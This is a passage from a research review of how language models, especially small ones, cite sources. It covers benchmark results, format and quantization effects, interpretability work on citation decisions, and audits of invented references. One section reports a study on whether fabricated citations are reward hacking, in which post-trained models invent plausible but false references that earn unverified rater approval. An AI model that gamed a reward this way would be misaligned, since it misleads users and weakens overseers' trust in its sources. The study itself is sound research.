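The evidence suggests that good answers tend to come with higher citation recall, but not with higher precision. The many existing rankings of small models by answer quality may therefore be only a partial guide to choosing one for citing.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight large models on 100 questions about research papers and required them to support their answers with quotations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and listed acceptable passages from each section of the paper needed for the answer. Citation precision is the share of a model's quotations that match a listed passage. Section coverage, which is closer to recall, is the share of needed sections from which the model quoted an acceptable passage. A Gemini model scored the answers' factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

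| Model | Factual accuracy | Citation precision | Section coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 0.723 | 0.955 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.99 | 0.491 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.98 | 0.569 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.97 | 0.647 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.91 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.91 | 0.744 | 0.776 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.80 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.75 | 0.660 | 0.636 |

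Nearly all the accuracy scores are at the top of the scale, while precision ranges from 0.49 to 0.78. Gemini 3 Flash has almost perfect accuracy and the lowest precision. Across the eight models, the correlation between accuracy and precision is −0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The correlation between accuracy and section coverage is 0.82, or 0.60 without GPT-OSS-120B. Imran and Solanky say Claude Opus 4.7 finds the right answers but cites too much, which would raise coverage and lower precision.

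Among small models too, those that answer more questions correctly tend to cite more of the evidence. Excluding Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation between the share of questions answered correctly and filtered recall is about 0.85 across the other eight small models in the MuSiQue table. There are exceptions, such as Phi-4-Mini, which answered fewer questions correctly than Llama-3.2-3B but cited more of the evidence.

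The choice of answer score can also affect how models rank. When Baturova and colleagues took the documents away from GPT-5-mini, its correctness fell from 0.73 to 0.47, but its relevance score, which measures whether it answered the question asked, fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. A model that ignored its sources could therefore still rank high on relevance alone.

A model that does better than another on one measure of citation quality can do worse on a different one. Seo and colleagues collected 761,495 citations from ten commercial search systems and checked whether each source supported the answer and whether it was a suitable type of source for the subject. GPT-5 misrepresented its source in 42.3% of its citations and chose an unsuitable one in 8.0%, while Claude Haiku misrepresented its source in 12.3% and chose an unsuitable one in 30.1%.

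Similar answers can conceal these differences. All ten systems reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's systems cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's systems cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80% to 100% of those citations.

Some of these findings don't apply to a small model that receives a fixed set of passages. Differences between providers explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, but each provider's search tool helps determine which sources its model sees. Model size made little difference within a provider, whereas Llama's filtered recall on MuSiQue rises from 14.1 to 54.3 between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Small models' answer scores also still differ enough that they can help narrow down the candidates for a task that needs complete evidence, but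 checking whether a model adds useless or misleading citations requires a separate test.

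## Why do small models leave out or misplace citations?

Small models usually find the passage that answers a question, so their bad citations probably don't come mainly from ignoring the passages. They leave out many citations because they struggle with the required format. When they misplace a citation, or cite one passage where two are needed, the cause is more likely a superficial cue, such as a name that appears in both the question and a passage. However, the direct evidence for such cues comes from one model answering very simple questions.

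### Do small models ignore the passages?

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Pandey argues that small models mostly do use what they retrieve. Pandey tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, which asks for single facts, and half from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. The models answered with no passages, with passages from BM25, with passages from a neural retriever, and with an "oracle" passage guaranteed to contain the answer. The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had no oracle run and answered only 200 questions.

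Pandey first ran each model without passages to find out what it already knew. A question counted as known if the answer matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. The 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the answers and the 1.5-billion-parameter model knew 9.0%. These are the shares of exact matches on the 756 questions that had an oracle passage:

| Questions | Passages | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
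|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Neural retriever | 0 | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| | Oracle | 0 | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Neural retriever | 0 | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| | Oracle | 0 | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Even with the answer in front of it, the 7B model gave an exact match for only 14.6% of the unknown questions. It also lost 41.6% of the answers it had known. (The zeros for the smallest model on known questions mean little, because it knew only 11 answers.)

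A program then sorted by type the 2,588 failures that occurred when models were given oracle passages. In 61% of the 7B model's failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer. Pandey concludes that small models often don't use the passage at all, and that improving how they use passages would help more than improving search.

Changing the instructions didn't help much. On 200 questions, the 3B model scored 12.0% when the prompt told it to answer from the retrieved passages and 12.5% when the prompt allowed it to fall back on its own knowledge. It scored 19.5% without any passages.

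### Did the oracle passages answer the questions?

Many of the oracle passages probably did not answer their questions, which weakens these results as evidence. Pandey chose passages that contained the answer as a string of characters. For the question "What country is the Jutland Peninsula in?", any passage with the word "Denmark" would have qualified, even if it did not mention Jutland.

The collection makes such accidental matches likely. It covered about 2% of English Wikipedia, so any given article had about a 2% chance of being in it. Yet Pandey found an oracle passage for 75.6% of the questions. Some facts appear in many articles, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

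The search results also support this. The neural retriever searched the same collection and returned the 20 passages closest to each question. At least one of them contained the answer string for 38.2% of the Natural Questions items and 30.6% of the HotpotQA items, an average of 34.4%. So the oracle passage was not among the 20 closest for at least 41.2% of all questions, which is more than half of those that had one. A passage that plainly answers a simple question should usually rank in the top 20 of 500,000, although a retriever can miss good evidence, particularly when a question combines several facts.

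Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by at most 1 percentage point, but that removes too few passages if half of them are unsuitable.

Unsuitable passages would also mean that some of the recorded failures were correct behavior. Pandey counts a model's reply as an error when it says it cannot tell from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. If the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying he wrote the music, that reply was correct. Similarly, a model should ignore an irrelevant passage, so little overlap between that passage and an answer from memory would not be a failure.

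Exact matching lowers the scores further. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counts as wrong because the reference answer is just "Canberra". When Pandey accepted answers like this, the 7B model's score on unknown questions rose from 14.6% to about 21%.

The losses on known questions are also hard to interpret, because those questions were chosen for perfect scores, which can't improve. Suppose a model has an even chance of giving an acceptable answer to each of 100 questions. About 50 will count as known after one run. If the model answers those 50 again without passages, it will get only about 25 right. The answers from Pandey's models may have varied less than this, but a longer prompt can change an answer's wording enough that it is no longer an exact match. Adding neutral text instead of passages would have shown how much of the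 loss is unrelated to retrieval.

The passages probably did some harm, because overall scores, which don't depend on the split, fell too. Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.0% without passages and 17.5% with the neural retriever's passages. Its word-overlap score also fell, from 34.5 to 25.3, so stricter matching alone doesn't explain the drop. But most of the retrieved passages lacked the answer, so the drop shows that irrelevant text can distract a small model, which is different from being unable to read relevant text.

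### What happens when a passage clearly contains the answer?

Small models do much better on RepliQA, the part of CiteControl in which one of 20 paragraphs answers the question. The four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters that Buchmann and Gurevych tested answered between 69% and 73% of these questions correctly. They could not have relied on memory, because the documents were written for the test. Without the paragraphs, even models with 32 billion parameters or more had average word-overlap scores below 20.

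CiteControl's more lenient scoring cannot explain most of the gap, since leniency added only about 6 points in Pandey's test. The rest probably comes from the worked examples in CiteControl's prompts and from paragraphs that actually answer the question.

Llama-3.2-1B allows a more direct test because it often answered correctly but cited the wrong paragraph. When a model generates a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information that token contributes. Buchmann and Gurevych averaged these weights over all the heads and ranked the paragraphs by their totals. When the model answered RepliQA questions correctly, the right paragraph ranked in the top two 99.8% of the time, but the model cited it only 41.4% of the time. On the yes-or-no questions, the figures were 93.0% and 44.6%.

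High attention weights on a paragraph suggest that the model probably did not overlook it, though they do not prove that the paragraph caused the answer. The model seems to have found the right text and then failed to write its number.

Small models still have trouble reading their input in some conditions. Chaganti refers to an experiment by Xia (2026) in which several small models recovered the same evidence less well from a long input than from a short one. But Chaganti's own 4-billion-parameter model supported more of its claims when it saw more of each source. Pandey's results show that small models can be poor at answering from retrieved text, but the results contain no citations, so they cannot explain why a model that answers correctly cites badly.

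### Trouble with the format

A model learns to follow instructions from training examples that pair a request with a good response. If few of those responses contain numbered citations, the model has to apply an unfamiliar rule to every sentence while also generating the answer.

Some public training data contains very few precise citations. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) combined seven public sources into 2.2 million examples. A keyword search found phrases such as "according to" or "the passage" in 36.9% of the responses, but found phrases that identify a particular passage, such as "passage 1", in only 0.5%. The search did not look for numbers in brackets, so the share of responses with precise citations may be somewhat higher. Companies' own training data may also differ.

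Small models also often mention a source without identifying it. When Subramanian and colleagues gave models passages and 6,345 questions, Llama-3.2-1B used phrases such as "according to the passage" in 35.4% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in 40.9%. A reader with five passages can't tell from such a phrase which one to open, and a program that looks for brackets counts the citation as missing.

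The smallest models can fail at formats much simpler than citations. Subramanian and colleagues asked models to answer medical questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Llama-3.2-1B wrote all three words in 321 of 500 cases, which at first made it look 80% accurate. Pythia 1.4B repeated part of the instructions in 276 cases, and its score fell from 44% to 9% when the researchers stopped counting words from the repeated text. Pythia is an older model without instruction training, so its failures are weak evidence about current products. But the tests show how a model can have useful information and still produce output that a program cannot score.

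### What enforcing the format changes

Yeginbergen and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much the format matters. They compared models given only written instructions with models under constrained decoding, which enforces the citation format but lets the model choose which document to cite. The table gives the F1 scores for citing the right documents.

| Dataset | Average documents supplied | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | Qwen3-8B, enforced | Gemma-3-12B, instructions only | Gemma-3-12B, enforced |
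|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 1.6 | 33.9 | 74.6 | 18.2 | 39.4 |
| ExpertQA | 3.3 | 56.4 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 56.1 |
| BioASQ | 5.0 | 58.1 | 43.4 | 36.6 | 38.9 |

Qwen3-8B's problem on ASQA seems to have been mostly format. The researchers had kept only documents with clear evidence, fewer than two per question on average, so a model that cited any of them would usually have scored well. Qwen3-8B scored 33.9, so many of its answers probably had no readable citation. Enforcing the structure more than doubled the score.

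On BioASQ, enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score, and this may be because the model produced valid citations but fewer of them. Enforcing the format can repair a model's malformed citations, but it does not lead it to cite more of the relevant documents. If all five documents were relevant, citing two would give a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57, while citing only one would lower F1 to 0.33.

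The models also tended to omit citations when the answer was only "yes" or "no". This is probably a format problem too, because a one-word answer does not look like a statement that needs a source. In CiteControl, where the prompt included worked examples, even Llama-3.2-1B included the citation marker on every yes-or-no question it answered correctly.

Worked examples may prevent many omissions, though CiteControl's short answers probably help too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run the same questions with and without the examples.

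### Chat templates

A chat template is the set of special markers that show a model where the system's instructions, the user's message and its own reply begin. Instruction training normally uses one template throughout. If a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the prompt like an ordinary document instead of following the instructions in it.

*As a Language Model* (2026) mentions an experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) in which turning the template on or off changed how much models relied on retrieved passages.

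The correct template does not always help. Subramanian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B produced strings of repeated characters when they used its documented message format. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the template lowered accuracy for all six models, each tested on 200 mathematics questions. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), however, a heavily compressed Phi-4-mini regained its ability to follow instructions only when the prompt used the template.

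None of these experiments measured citations, so the size of the effect on missing markers is unknown. But they show that a template can improve or worsen a small model's output, so a designer who sees many missing markers has reason to test the template before blaming the model's size.

### Does compression cause missing citations?

People often compress small models from 16 bits per parameter to about 4 so that they fit on laptops and phones. The resulting rounding errors could weaken a fragile skill such as adding a citation marker to every sentence.

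In an early test, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to predict a user's product ratings from earlier reviews, or write a title in the style of a particular researcher. When given as many retrieved examples as would fit into 4,096 tokens, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 had an 80% higher rating error than the 16-bit version. The error rose by 23% for Llama 3 and fell slightly for OpenChat. Llama 3's score for titles fell by only 2.6%. The effect depended on the model and the task, and neither task involved citations.

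Later work has measured instruction-following more directly. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested 13 compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One of the tests was IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format. Another was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the results for the original and the three smallest versions:

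| Version | Reduction in size | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| 3 bits, large | 73% | 79.1 | 74.1 |
| 3 bits, medium | 75% | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| 3 bits, small | 77% | 73.9 | 68.3 |

Instruction-following barely changed until the last step, while mathematical performance fell more. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models keep most of their performance at 4 bits, vary widely at 3 bits and usually get much worse at 2. Ordinary 4-bit compression is therefore unlikely to be the main reason small models omit citations.

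Compressing a model's cache is riskier. The cache stores the results of processing earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to repeat the work for each new one. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B followed all the instructions in about 64% of IFEval prompts with a 16-bit cache but 16.8% with a 6-bit cache. If citation markers are missing because of cache compression, a reader might blame the model instead of a setting in the software that ran it.

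Cache compression can also weaken the link between an answer and its sources without making the answer wrong. In *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026) compressed stored caches of retrieved documents for the same model. At 4 bits, accuracy fell. Among answers that stayed correct, the documents' support for the answer weakened in more than 90% of the cases where it changed. The damage was greater when there were more passages or when some were irrelevant, and both conditions are common in real searches.

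If a compressed model omits a few more citation markers than the uncompressed model in a single comparison, that is weak evidence that compression was responsible. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) covers eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In six of them, rearranging the questions that a computer processed together changed 57% to 119% as many of the 8-bit version's answers as compression had.

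### How does Llama-3.1-8B decide whether to cite?

Even when a model has found the evidence and can follow the format, it may not write the opening bracket that starts a citation. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B to find out what determines whether it does.

They gave the model a document with one sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for Uganda's capital. They then repeated the question with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure and length. They told the model to cite the document only if it used it. For the main analysis, they selected questions of a single type on which the model was clearly more likely to write an opening bracket than a full stop with the relevant document, and the reverse with the irrelevant one.

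The model processes the text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each token separately. The numbers these parts produce are called activations.

Van Dort and Heuss used a method called activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model with the relevant document and save its activations.
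2. Run it again with the irrelevant document, but replace one activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far this moves the model towards citing.

Let D be the model's raw score for "[" minus its raw score for the full stop. A positive D means that the model prefers to cite. The effect of a patch is

score = (D after patching − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

Suppose D is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises D from −2 to −1, the score is (−1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2, so that activation alone restores a fifth of the preference for citing. A score of 1 would mean the patch restores the full preference. The researchers also did the reverse, copying activations from the irrelevant run into the relevant one to see which parts the model needs in order to cite.

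#### A matching name

The feed-forward block in the first layer adds information to the name "Uganda" where it appears in the document. The model then passes this information to the same name in the question.

The question is the same in both runs, so any difference in the activation at this second "Uganda" must come from the document. Van Dort and Heuss could restore or remove the model's tendency to cite by replacing that activation. They infer that it indicates that the document has already mentioned the name.

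#### The middle layers and the final choice

Many attention heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the choice of whether to cite. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This difference is consistent with a model that cites only when several conditions hold at once, since breaking any one of them would prevent a citation but meeting only one would not produce it. This could also explain why small models omit citation markers so easily.

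The signals combine at the end of the answer, just after "Kampala". Parts of the later layers, including a head in layer 24, increase the citation bracket's score relative to the full stop's. The method measures only the difference between the two scores, so it cannot show whether these parts raise the bracket's score or lower the full stop's.

### Is a matching name really a shallow cue?

Van Dort and Heuss's test cannot fully establish their claim that matching names is a shallow heuristic. Every relevant document both named the subject of the question and contained the answer. The irrelevant documents were random sentences with the same structure, so they would rarely have named that subject. A model that checked for the answer would therefore have behaved the same way as one that only matched names.

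A model might cite a document because it supports the answer, or only because it contains a name from the question. To test which, one could ask for the capital of Uganda and supply a document that says only "Uganda joined the United Nations in 1962." If the model answered "Kampala" from memory and cited this document, the matching name would have been enough to prompt the citation.

Matching names between the question and the document also doesn't explain which passages models fail to cite when a question needs several. In the Kinshasa example, the question and passage [2] both name the DR Congo, so a model that relied on this cue should cite [2], but models usually omit it. The model may use one cue to decide whether to cite at all and another, such as a match with the answer, to decide which passage to cite.

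A document's position may also affect whether models cite it. On BioASQ, Yeginbergen and colleagues found that 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents, compared with 40% if citations were spread evenly. They connect this with the known tendency of models to neglect the middle of a long input, but here the models neglected the last document as well. The models may have stopped once they had enough support, or the best documents may have come first. Shuffling the documents would show whether position itself matters.

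### Strengthening the parts that produce citations

Van Dort and Heuss next tested whether changing the strength of the parts they had found would correct bad citations. They selected parts with a patching score above a threshold and multiplied each part's output by a constant.

| Problem | Threshold | Output multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 0.10 | 1.2 | More than 90% restored |
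| Citations to irrelevant documents | 0.20 | 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |

The changes had little effect on whether the answers were correct. This is good evidence that the selected parts help cause citations and are not just active at the same time. The second result is much less precise than the first because it comes from only 13 cases. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

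When the researchers applied one setting to the whole dataset, strengthening the parts produced more correct citations but also slightly more citations to irrelevant documents. Weakening them reduced both. Multiplying by 1.1 gave the best balance. The adjustment therefore seems mainly to change how often the model cites, and does much less to improve how well it distinguishes appropriate citations from inappropriate ones.

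The same parts also had some effect on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite all the required documents and no others. Without any adjustment, it did this for about 7 of the 6,808 questions (0.1%). A multiplier of 1.2 raised this to about 160 questions (2.4%). With a multiplier of 1.3, the number of questions with both a correct answer and perfect citations rose from 4 to 124. The relative gains were large, but the model still failed on about 98% of the questions.

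Strengthening the citation parts of the model also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may cite through a process separate from the one that produces the answer, but if the two were completely separate, the answers should not have improved. Some of the citation parts may also carry information from the documents into the answer. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

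The very low starting score on HotpotQA probably reflects the format as well as the model's internal cues. The instructions that van Dort and Heuss describe contain no worked examples and mention only the marker [1]. Some outputs named a source in words, such as "from Document 1", which the scoring did not accept. In CiteControl, the same model saw three worked examples and gave a correct answer with complete evidence for about 6% of the MuSiQue questions, compared with 1.8% on HotpotQA after the adjustment. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and CiteControl tolerates one extra citation, but it suggests that a few examples in the prompt may help this model at least as much as adjusting its internal calculations.

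## Why do models invent references, and does retrieval stop it?

A model invents references mainly because it has memorized most publications too poorly to reproduce their details, yet still writes references when a user asks for sources. Retrieval helps because the model can copy a title or a passage number instead of recalling it. But models that search the web still get bibliographic details wrong and cite some web addresses that do not work.

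### How researchers count invented references

Invented references are easiest to measure when a model must cite papers from memory. Researchers ask the model for a list of papers on a topic, and a program looks up each one in bibliographic databases such as OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The program counts a reference as real if it is similar enough to the closest record it finds.

What an audit measures depends on how closely a reference must match a real paper. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares only titles. Its program counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and converts the count into a similarity score. A reference counts as real if the score is above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. This test misses wrong authors when the title is real, and it rejects references to real papers if the title is garbled.

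Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, give partial credit instead. A matching field earns its full weight, a contradicted field loses it, and a field that the program cannot confirm earns nothing. The title and the identifier (a permanent code for the paper) have weights of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal 0.15 each. Suppose a model gives the right title and authors, the wrong year, a journal that the program cannot confirm, and no identifier. The missing identifier drops out of the calculation, and the score is

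(0.25 + 0.20 − 0.15 + 0) / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.40

The researchers multiply this by a score for relevance to the topic and call the result quality.

A failed search does not prove that a paper doesn't exist, because no database is complete. Human reviewers checked 288 of the references and found that the program had never accepted a fake one but had failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained an error. Smith co-founded the service that runs the program, so the other four researchers did this check.

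### Why small models remember so few papers

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. For 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, quality followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

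P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Quality therefore stays near zero when P and S are small, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. These are the values that the formula gives:

| Works on the topic | 1B model | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
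|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Making the model ten times as large adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets, while having ten times as many works on the topic adds only 0.46. A model with a tenth of the parameters would therefore need a topic with about 1,600 times as many works to reach the same quality. Even on "energy", the largest topic, the formula gives an 8-billion-parameter model a quality of only 0.34.

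The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores facts. Each fact corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are far more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. When the model recalls one fact, it also picks up interference from the others. The fact's own signal grows with the number of times it appeared in training, and the interference shrinks as the model grows. If N is the number of dimensions available for facts, the model recalls a fact when

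signal > 1 / √N (approximately)

Quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the interference, so the model can recall facts with half the signal strength. This would explain why larger models remember more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality, so its prediction for a single model can be far off. It gives Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the same value, but they scored 0.322 and 0.054. Differences in training probably account for much of that gap. The superposition account is less certain than the curve because the researchers could not see the models' training data and did not examine their internal calculations. The curve is also unreliable far outside the tested range. The paper estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to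 reach a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout, but its published constants give about 33 trillion.

### What a model writes when its memory fails

Models at the bottom of the curve seem to treat a reference as a template and fill each slot with something common. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 215 references, and the program could verify only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared on all 24 topics.

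Llama's references improve gradually as the model gets larger. The program fully verified 30% of them at 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Many of the rest were real papers with some details wrong.

A list of known fake references would not catch many inventions, because models rarely produce the same ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 50 passages, each linked to an invented reference that someone had already published. The titles of the models' references hardly resembled those of the published fakes, with an average similarity of 0.34 out of 1.

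References that a model repeats across replies are more likely to be real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave each prompt to a model three times. A reference that appeared in only one reply matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for one that appeared in at least two. This fits the memory explanation, since a model should recall a strongly stored paper every time but may fill a gap differently on each attempt. Repetition may be a weaker sign that a reference is real for the smallest models, which can also repeat a template.

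### Why two large audits give different rates

In the GhostCite audit, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% of each model's references were invalid. Naser tested ten commercial models on engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology, and reports rates of 11% to 57%. The audits covered mostly different models, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because they also disagree about two models that both tested:

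| Model | GhostCite | Naser, strict threshold | Naser, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

Naser's matching score ranges from 0 to 100 and depends 60% on the title, 20% on the authors and 20% on the year. The main results count every reference below 80 as invented. With a threshold of 65, the invention rates of the ten models fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. These lower rates seem closer to the share of cited papers that do not exist, because another model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them to be real. The rates in the main results therefore include many real papers cited with distorted details.

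Naser's rates also appear to include an easier task. Some prompts listed candidate papers and told the model to choose five. When models had to answer from memory, they invented 74.1% of their references if the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% if it asked for foundational ones. But the rate over all 69,557 references is 41.7%, lower than either figure, so the prompts with a list must have brought it down.

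The rate of invalid references also varies with the subject and date of the papers cited. In GhostCite, DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the "other" category. Across all the models, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The higher rate for recent papers fits the memory explanation, because these papers are rare or absent in training data.

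Neither audit provides much evidence about small models. The only model in GhostCite with fewer than 8 billion parameters is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance designed to operate computer interfaces. It had a rate of 78.6%, and fewer than half of its replies followed the requested format. A general-purpose model of the same size might do better. The results for Llama 3.2 1B and the two 8-billion-parameter models in *Predictable Confabulations* are more useful, but they cover only 24 topics and one prompt.

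### Does training reward invention?

Post-training may explain why a model invents a reference when it cannot remember the right one, which weak memory alone does not explain. In post-training, developers teach a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If the people or programs rating the answers prefer those with sources but do not check them, an invented reference earns the same reward as a real one.

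*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests this idea on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, using open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters before and after post-training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations in the prompt raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but lowered it in the three original base models. Across the first twelve versions tested, the effect of asking for citations on the fabrication rate was 47.8 percentage points larger after post-training than before.

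Part of this increase may be trivial, because a model that gives more references has more chances to invent one. The study therefore also used prompts that asked for answers of similar length without mentioning citations, to separate the effect of asking for citations from the effect of asking for more text. The remaining effect was 28.4 points, or 12.6 points in the analysis planned in advance. This is reasonable evidence that asking for citations itself makes post-trained models invent references more often, although the size of the effect is uncertain and the program checking the references often disagreed with people.

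The study is weaker evidence that the reward is to blame. Its prediction was that post-training would increase invention most on the questions where invention was most tempting, and this did not happen. A model that had only learned to follow instructions could behave the same way. Settling the question would require training similar models with different rewards.

Naser concludes that models invent references only because users ask for them. The evidence is a control condition in which none of 3,030 replies contained a reference. But the prompt in that condition told the models not to cite any papers, so the result shows only that the models followed that instruction.

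### Have the newest models stopped?

Large models now invent far fewer references than early versions of ChatGPT did. A 2023 study found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated that study by sending the same requests for short literature reviews to newer models. They found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, "though some models still do". Turner's (2026) blog post about the research, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as at or near zero.

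Queen and Zou tested 20 models, large and small, but their conclusion does not show that the small ones have improved as much. They fitted a trend line by release date and call a finding "expired" when the trend falls to a fifth of the original effect or less, even if the effect remains strong in some models. For a finding that began at 55%, a fifth is 11%. A small model could therefore still invent many references even when the finding counts as expired.

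*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports that recent models still often fabricate references. Fabrication rates across all 26 models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every field.

These results may differ because a model writing a short review can choose papers it recalls well, while a model asked for a reference for a particular biomedical passage has less choice. The models also differ, so both results can be right. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the size curve is a better guide than the success of GPT-6.1 Sol.

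### Does web search correct the details?

Access to a search tool does not guarantee correct references. In GhostCite, turning on online search had no consistent effect on the share of invalid references. The models had to produce 10 to 30 references per request, and a model with a search tool may not use it to check each one.

Models do better when they only need to look up a paper that the user names. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three large models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked them to write a BibTeX entry, a standard bibliographic record, for each paper. Of the fields scored, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were invented. The rest were partly correct or belonged to another paper.

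An error rate of 1.8% sounds small, but an entry has about eight scored fields. The models invented roughly one field for every seven entries, and only 50.9% of the entries were correct throughout. The table shows how accuracy depended on the paper:

| Correct fields | Popular papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Identifier | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
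| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The author figures are generous because an answer needed only the first author's surname to count as correct. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, overall author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, often because the model had shortened the list.

The researchers interpret the lower scores for recent papers as evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but recent papers are also harder to find. The quality of the search tool probably matters too, since Gemini 3 Flash still got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

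Some errors came from retrieving the wrong paper, in which case the authors, title and journal tended to be wrong together. In other entries, only one detail was wrong. Readers can easily miss both kinds of error, because a real title with an incorrect year or co-author looks like a normal reference.

Software can supply the details of a reference more reliably than a model can. Rao and Callison-Burch used a program to fetch each paper's record from bibliographic services and then had the model revise its entry. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. They didn't test small models, so the error rate for a small model with the same search results is unknown.

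### When a web address does not work

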